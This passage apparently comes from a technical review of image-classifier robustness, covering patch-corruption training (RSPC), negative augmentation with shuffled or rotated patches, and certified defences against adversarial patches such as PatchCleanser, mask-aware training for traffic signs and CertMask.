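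RVT, a vision transformer designed for robustness, had 63.8% confidence in the correct class for one intact image. Adding the strongest ImageNet-C noise to a random 10% of the image's patches lowered this by only 2.5 points, because much of their content stayed visible. Replacing the same patches completely with random noise lowered it to 17.3%, and an adversarial attack on them lowered it to 3.1%.

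The researchers then tested 100 random masks on every ImageNet validation image, each replacing 10% of the patches with noise. Accuracy ranged from about 60% to 75%, compared with 79.2% on intact images. If each of the 50,000 images received one random mask, chance would shift accuracy by only about 0.2 points. The wide range probably comes from sorting each image's masks by how much harm they do. If so, the lower figure is close to the accuracy under the worst of the 100 masks for each image.

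The noise also changed where the network attended in the rest of the image. Guo and colleagues measured this by comparing the attention weights before and after the edit, $a$ and $a'$:

$$\cos(a, a') = \frac{a \cdot a'}{\|a\|\,\|a'\|}$$

The similarity between two attention patterns is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they don't overlap. In one example, it averaged 0.43 across RVT's layers before training with the proposed method and 0.91 after.

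The method is called RSPC, for "reducing sensitivity to patch corruptions". A small second network, $C$, chooses 10% of the patches and replaces them with noise, which gives the edited image $\hat{x}$. The classifier $F$ learns to keep its features stable, while $C$ learns to pick the patches that change them most:

$$\min_F \max_C \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \|F_l(x) - F_l(\hat{x})\|\right]$$

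$F_l$ is the features after layer $l$ of $L$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the intact image. Without it, the classifier could reduce the feature distance to zero by giving every image the same features. The small network tended to choose key parts of the object, such as a dog's eyes.

On local tests, RSPC raised RVT's accuracy under random masks and made the models more robust to Patch-Fool, an attack that optimises individual patches. It also modestly improved robustness to global corruption at every model size. The table shows how much each part of the method contributed for FAN-B-Hybrid, another robust transformer. A lower corruption error is better.

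| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Mean corruption error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 83.9% | 46.1 |
| Clean images and images with noisy patches | 84.1% | 45.8 |
| Feature matching, random patches | 84.1% | 45.6 |
| Feature matching, patches chosen by $C$ | 84.2% | 44.5 |

Most of the 1.6-point improvement came from the choice of patches. Adding edited images to the training set alone gained 0.3 points, which could be chance. Because RSPC trains on noise, Guo and colleagues also calculated the error without the three noise corruptions. It still fell from 48.1 to 46.8, so RSPC also helped against kinds of damage absent from its edits. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, rose from 39.6% to 41.1%.

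### Training a model not to recognise shuffled images

In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train models not to recognise edited images. They use three edits: shuffling the patches, rotating each patch in place by a random multiple of 90 degrees, and infilling, which covers the centre of the image with patches from its border. They argue that a model shouldn't recognise the results because people mostly can't.

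A ViT-B/16 model classified 84.1% of intact images correctly and 57.8% of images shuffled in 32-pixel patches. With 24-pixel patches, which don't line up with the model's 16-pixel tokens, it scored 32.9%. A comparable convolutional network scored 9.2%.

To test how useful the surviving features were, Qin and colleagues trained another ViT-B/16 only on shuffled images. It reached 79.1% accuracy on intact ImageNet images, only 5 points below the normal model. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes, it scored 17 points below the normal model, losing almost half of that model's accuracy. They conclude that these features are useful but not robust. The experiment shows that a model that can't use the arrangement of patches does poorly on drawings, but not that the same features harm a model that can also use the arrangement.

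The remedy adds a penalty for recognising edited images to the ordinary loss. In one version, the correct answer for an edited image $\tilde{x}$ is complete uncertainty, with equal probability for all $K$ classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(\tilde{x})$$

With 1,000 classes, this loss is lowest, at about 6.9, when the model gives every class a probability of 0.1%. If it gives "dog" 90% and splits the rest evenly among the other classes, the loss rises to 9.2. Another version, the distance loss, pushes the model's probabilities for the edited image away from those for the original.

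The table gives accuracies in percent, even for ImageNet-C, so higher is better in every column. Rand-Augment is a common set of random, label-preserving changes to training images.

| Training of ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.6 | 6.7 | 50.8 | 20.3 |
| Ordinary, with rotated patches as negatives | 78.2 | 7.0 | 52.4 | 21.4 |
| Rand-Augment | 79.1 | 7.2 | 55.2 | 23.0 |
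| Rand-Augment, with shuffled negatives | 79.3 | 7.7 | 56.2 | 23.4 |
| Rand-Augment, with rotated negatives | 79.3 | 8.1 | 56.4 | 23.8 |
| Rand-Augment, with infilled negatives | 79.2 | 7.8 | 56.4 | 24.0 |
| Rand-Augment, ten times more pretraining images | 84.4 | 28.7 | 67.2 | 38.7 |
| The same, with shuffled negatives (distance loss) | 84.5 | 29.7 | 68.0 | 39.6 |

The negative examples helped on all three robustness sets, usually by about a point or less. Rand-Augment alone added 4.4 points on ImageNet-C, so the negatives supplement ordinary augmentation. The negatives helped more as the corruption became more severe. Combining shuffled negatives and the distance loss with Rand-Augment lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 0.4 points.

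After this training, accuracy on the shuffled, rotated and infilled images fell almost to chance. A standard shuffling test would therefore rank these models last, although they do better than the original models on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

Guo and colleagues reward a model for responding the same way after an edit, because their edit hides a tenth of the image and the rest normally still shows the object. The label is therefore still correct, and a changed answer is a mistake. Qin and colleagues penalise this stability because they believe their edits destroy the object, so a model that still confidently answers "dog" is relying on disconnected pieces. A model could meet both goals if it used many parts of the dog and the way they fit together.

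The disagreement is about edits of intermediate strength. In the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, people recognised images in nine shuffled pieces almost as well as intact ones, so it would be wrong to teach a model that nine large pieces of a dog contain no dog. Stability should therefore be rewarded when people can still recognise the edited image and penalised when they can't.

### How PatchCleanser removes an unknown patch

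An adversarial patch can't affect a classifier once a mask covers it completely. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) masks the image at many positions. In its threat model, the attacker controls every pixel in one square region, can put that region anywhere and knows exactly how the defence works. The defender knows only the patch's maximum size.

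The masks must form a covering set, which means that for every possible patch position, at least one mask hides the whole patch. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart, the masks must be at least

$$m = p + s - 1$$

pixels wide, a condition that *PatchCURE* (2023), a later defence, restates. The reason is simple. The nearest mask that starts at or before the patch's left edge may start up to $s-1$ pixels earlier, and it still has to reach the patch's right edge.

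Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, apply this to 32×32 traffic-sign images with a 5×5 patch, which covers 2.4% of the image. With masks starting every 5 pixels, each mask must be 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 pixels wide, and a 6×6 grid of 36 masks covers every patch position. For example, a patch in columns 13 to 17 and rows 22 to 26 lies inside the mask covering columns 10 to 18 and rows 20 to 28, counting from zero.

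One round of masking isn't enough. If only one of the 36 masks hides the patch, the attacker may be able to make the other 35 answers wrong, so a majority vote fails. Trusting the odd one out doesn't work either, because on a clean image the odd answer may come from a mask that hides the object. PatchCleanser therefore uses a second round:

1. Classify the image under each mask separately. If all answers agree, return that answer.
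2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the most common one. Keep it in place, add every mask in the set as a second mask, and classify the image again each time. If all these answers match the answer under the first mask alone, return it.
3. If no answer passes this check, return the most common answer from the first round.

### Why correct two-mask answers guarantee recovery

Let $x$ be a clean image with the correct label $y$, and let $f(x \odot m_i \odot m_j)$ be the classifier's answer with masks $m_i$ and $m_j$ in place. The image receives a certificate if

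$$f(x \odot m_i \odot m_j) = y \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

including $i = j$, which means a single mask. With 36 masks there are 630 different pairs and 36 single masks, so the test requires

$$\frac{36 \times 37}{2} = 666$$

correct predictions.

Now suppose an attacker adds a patch, which turns $x$ into $x'$. Some mask $m^*$ covers it. Whatever the other mask is, the patch is gone once $m^*$ is in place:

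$$x' \odot m_i \odot m^* = x \odot m_i \odot m^*$$

The classifier therefore gives the correct answer $y$ under $m^*$ alone, and under $m^*$ combined with any other mask. This leaves three possibilities.

If all first-round answers agree, they are all $y$, because $m^*$, which covers the patch, gives $y$. If they disagree and the most common answer is wrong, PatchCleanser checks $m^*$ in the second round, and its answer passes because every second mask also gives $y$. A wrong answer from another mask $m_i$ fails because adding $m^*$ removes the patch and changes the answer to $y$. If the most common answer is $y$, all the differing answers are wrong and fail for the same reason, so PatchCleanser returns $y$ in the last step.

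The proof holds for any classifier architecture, provided the masks always use the same fill. If an inpainting model filled $m_i$ while the patch was still visible, the new content could depend on the patch, and covering the patch afterwards wouldn't remove that influence. Inpainting can make a masking test cleaner, but here the model would have to fill both masked regions together.

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same erasure step for robots that act on camera images. A robot's movements are continuous and rarely match exactly under different masks, so the method accepts differences up to a tolerance calibrated on runs without an attack. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that assign several labels to one image.

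### What limits certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test images that pass the two-mask test. It is a lower bound on the defended classifier's accuracy under any attack that meets the assumptions. Users can't use the test to check whether the answer for a new photograph is safe, because it requires the correct label.

Earlier certified defences mostly relied on networks with small receptive fields, such as BagNet, so that a patch could corrupt only a few features. According to Xiang and colleagues, this limited the defences' clean accuracy on ImageNet to about 55%. PatchCleanser reached 83.9% and certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image.

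Many images fail the test because two masks can hide a small object completely. In other cases the object is still partly visible, and the classifier makes an avoidable error. Saha and colleagues reduced these errors with a training method called Greedy Cutout, which finds the mask that raises the classification loss most, then the second mask that raises it most when added to the first. With 36 masks, this takes 71 runs per image, compared with 666 for trying every combination. As with RSPC, choosing harmful masks worked better than choosing random ones. For a ViT-B/16 and a patch covering 3% of the image, certified accuracy rose from 58.1% with random Cutout to 62.3% with Greedy Cutout.

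### The traffic-sign experiment

Traffic signs are a difficult case because a small symbol in the middle often determines the class. Saxena, Verma and colleagues used GTSRB, a German collection with 43 classes of signs, and first measured how often each single mask made a small convolutional network fail. The error rate was about 3% for masks at the border and 50% to 59% for the four masks over the centre. None of the 651 speed-limit signs received a certificate, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike once the digits are hidden.

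An image can't be certified if the model misclassifies it under even one mask or pair of masks. If each of the 666 predictions were correct 99.9% of the time and the errors were independent, only $0.999^{666} \approx 51\%$ of images would pass. In practice, errors tend to fall on the same images, so more would pass.

The proposed remedy, mask-aware training, trains the network on images with two of the defence's own masks applied. Half the time, one of these masks comes from the inner 4×4 positions of the grid. This raises the share of training images with at least one of the four central masks from 21% to about 27%. The defence doesn't change, so the proof still holds. The table gives results in percent for 2,000 test images. ResNet-50 used larger images, with the patch and masks enlarged to match.

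| Network and training | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Certified | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

The defence lowered accuracy under attack when the networks had ordinary training, because they misclassified too many masked images, but it helped both networks after mask-aware training. The attack targeted the undefended classifier, so the defended ResNet-50's accuracy of 85.7% is probably too optimistic for an attacker who adapts to the defence. Its accuracy under the strongest possible attack on these images must lie between 60.0% and 85.7%.

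Saxena, Verma and colleagues measured the gain from 4.8% to 60.0% against ordinary networks that weren't trained on masks, so it doesn't show that mask-aware training is better than Cutout. They label these networks "original PatchCleanser", but PatchCleanser fine-tunes its classifiers with Cutout, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

Without the defence, mask-aware training also lowered the small network's accuracy under attack from 76.1% to 70.0%. Learning to classify signs with black squares on them therefore doesn't by itself protect against adversarial patches.

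The certificate guarantees the correct answer under the allowed patches, but it also does not show what evidence the network uses. When a central mask hides most of a digit, the network may rely on the digit's remaining edges or on something accidental in the surroundings, which might fail on another road. The paper gives no separate certified accuracy for speed-limit signs after training, which would show whether the hardest cases improved.

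### Reducing the cost

With more masks, each one can be smaller, which hides less of the image but requires more runs of the classifier. *PatchCURE* can apply double masking to features inside the network instead of to the image, so the early layers need to run only once. Those layers must have small receptive fields, or the patch would affect features outside the masked area.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drops PatchCleanser's second round of masking. It arranges the masks so that exactly $k$ of them cover each possible patch, usually with $k = 6$. If the predictions disagree and one class appears exactly $k$ times, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise it returns the most common prediction. With $n$ masks, this requires running the model $n$ times, while checking all pairs requires $n(n+1)/2$ runs. For a ViT on ImageNet and a patch covering 3% of the image, Lyu and colleagues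 report a certified accuracy of 74.0%, compared with 59.0% for PatchCleanser.

The saving depends on how many masks each method needs. On a 224-pixel image, a 3% patch is about 39 pixels wide and CertMask's masks are 56 pixels wide. For $k = 6$, the paper's formula then gives

$$\left\lceil \frac{3 \times 224}{56 - 39} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{2 \times 224}{56 - 39} \right\rceil = 40 \times 27 = 1{,}080$$

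masks. PatchCleanser with 36 larger masks needs 36 runs if all answers agree and at most 666 otherwise. CertMask is much cheaper for the same number of masks, but not necessarily in practice. With $k = 1$ it needs only 196 masks and reaches a certified accuracy of 78.6%, although clean accuracy falls from 84.5% to 82.0%.

A more serious problem with the guarantee is that none of the paper's four theorems proves that the voting rule returns the correct answer. They concern how masks cover a patch and how many masks that takes. Suppose six masks hide the patch and all give "dog". The attacker may influence the other 1,074 answers. If one of them is also "dog" and the rest are "cat", then "dog" appears seven times, not six, and CertMask returns "cat". An attacker may find it hard to control the answers so precisely, but a certificate has to rule out that possibility. Until someone proves the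 voting rule correct under suitable conditions, CertMask's certified accuracies aren't directly comparable with PatchCleanser's.

### Edits outside the certificate

A certificate covers only patches that fit inside a square of the chosen size, whatever their shape. In the 32-pixel traffic-sign images, a 5-pixel patch corresponds to a sticker about 9 centimetres wide if a 60-centimetre sign fills the picture. A patch one pixel wider is not fully covered by any of the 36 masks at more than a quarter of its possible positions. The classifier may still answer correctly there, but the proof no longer applies.

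The proof also fails for two separate patches if no single mask covers both. Xiang and colleagues note that their method can be adapted to several patches. One way is to treat every pair of masks as a single mask, so that one of the new masks covers both patches. Certification then has to check every combination of up to four of the original masks. With 36 masks, that takes 66,711 predictions per image instead of 666, with up to four regions of the image masked at once.

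Shuffling moves content across the whole image, so no small mask can undo it. Even swapping two distant cells changes two regions at once. A small mask can't undo fog, blur or noise either. If a clear photograph of a sign passes the two-mask test, the certificate covers only patched versions of that photograph. A photograph of the same sign in fog would have to pass the test separately.
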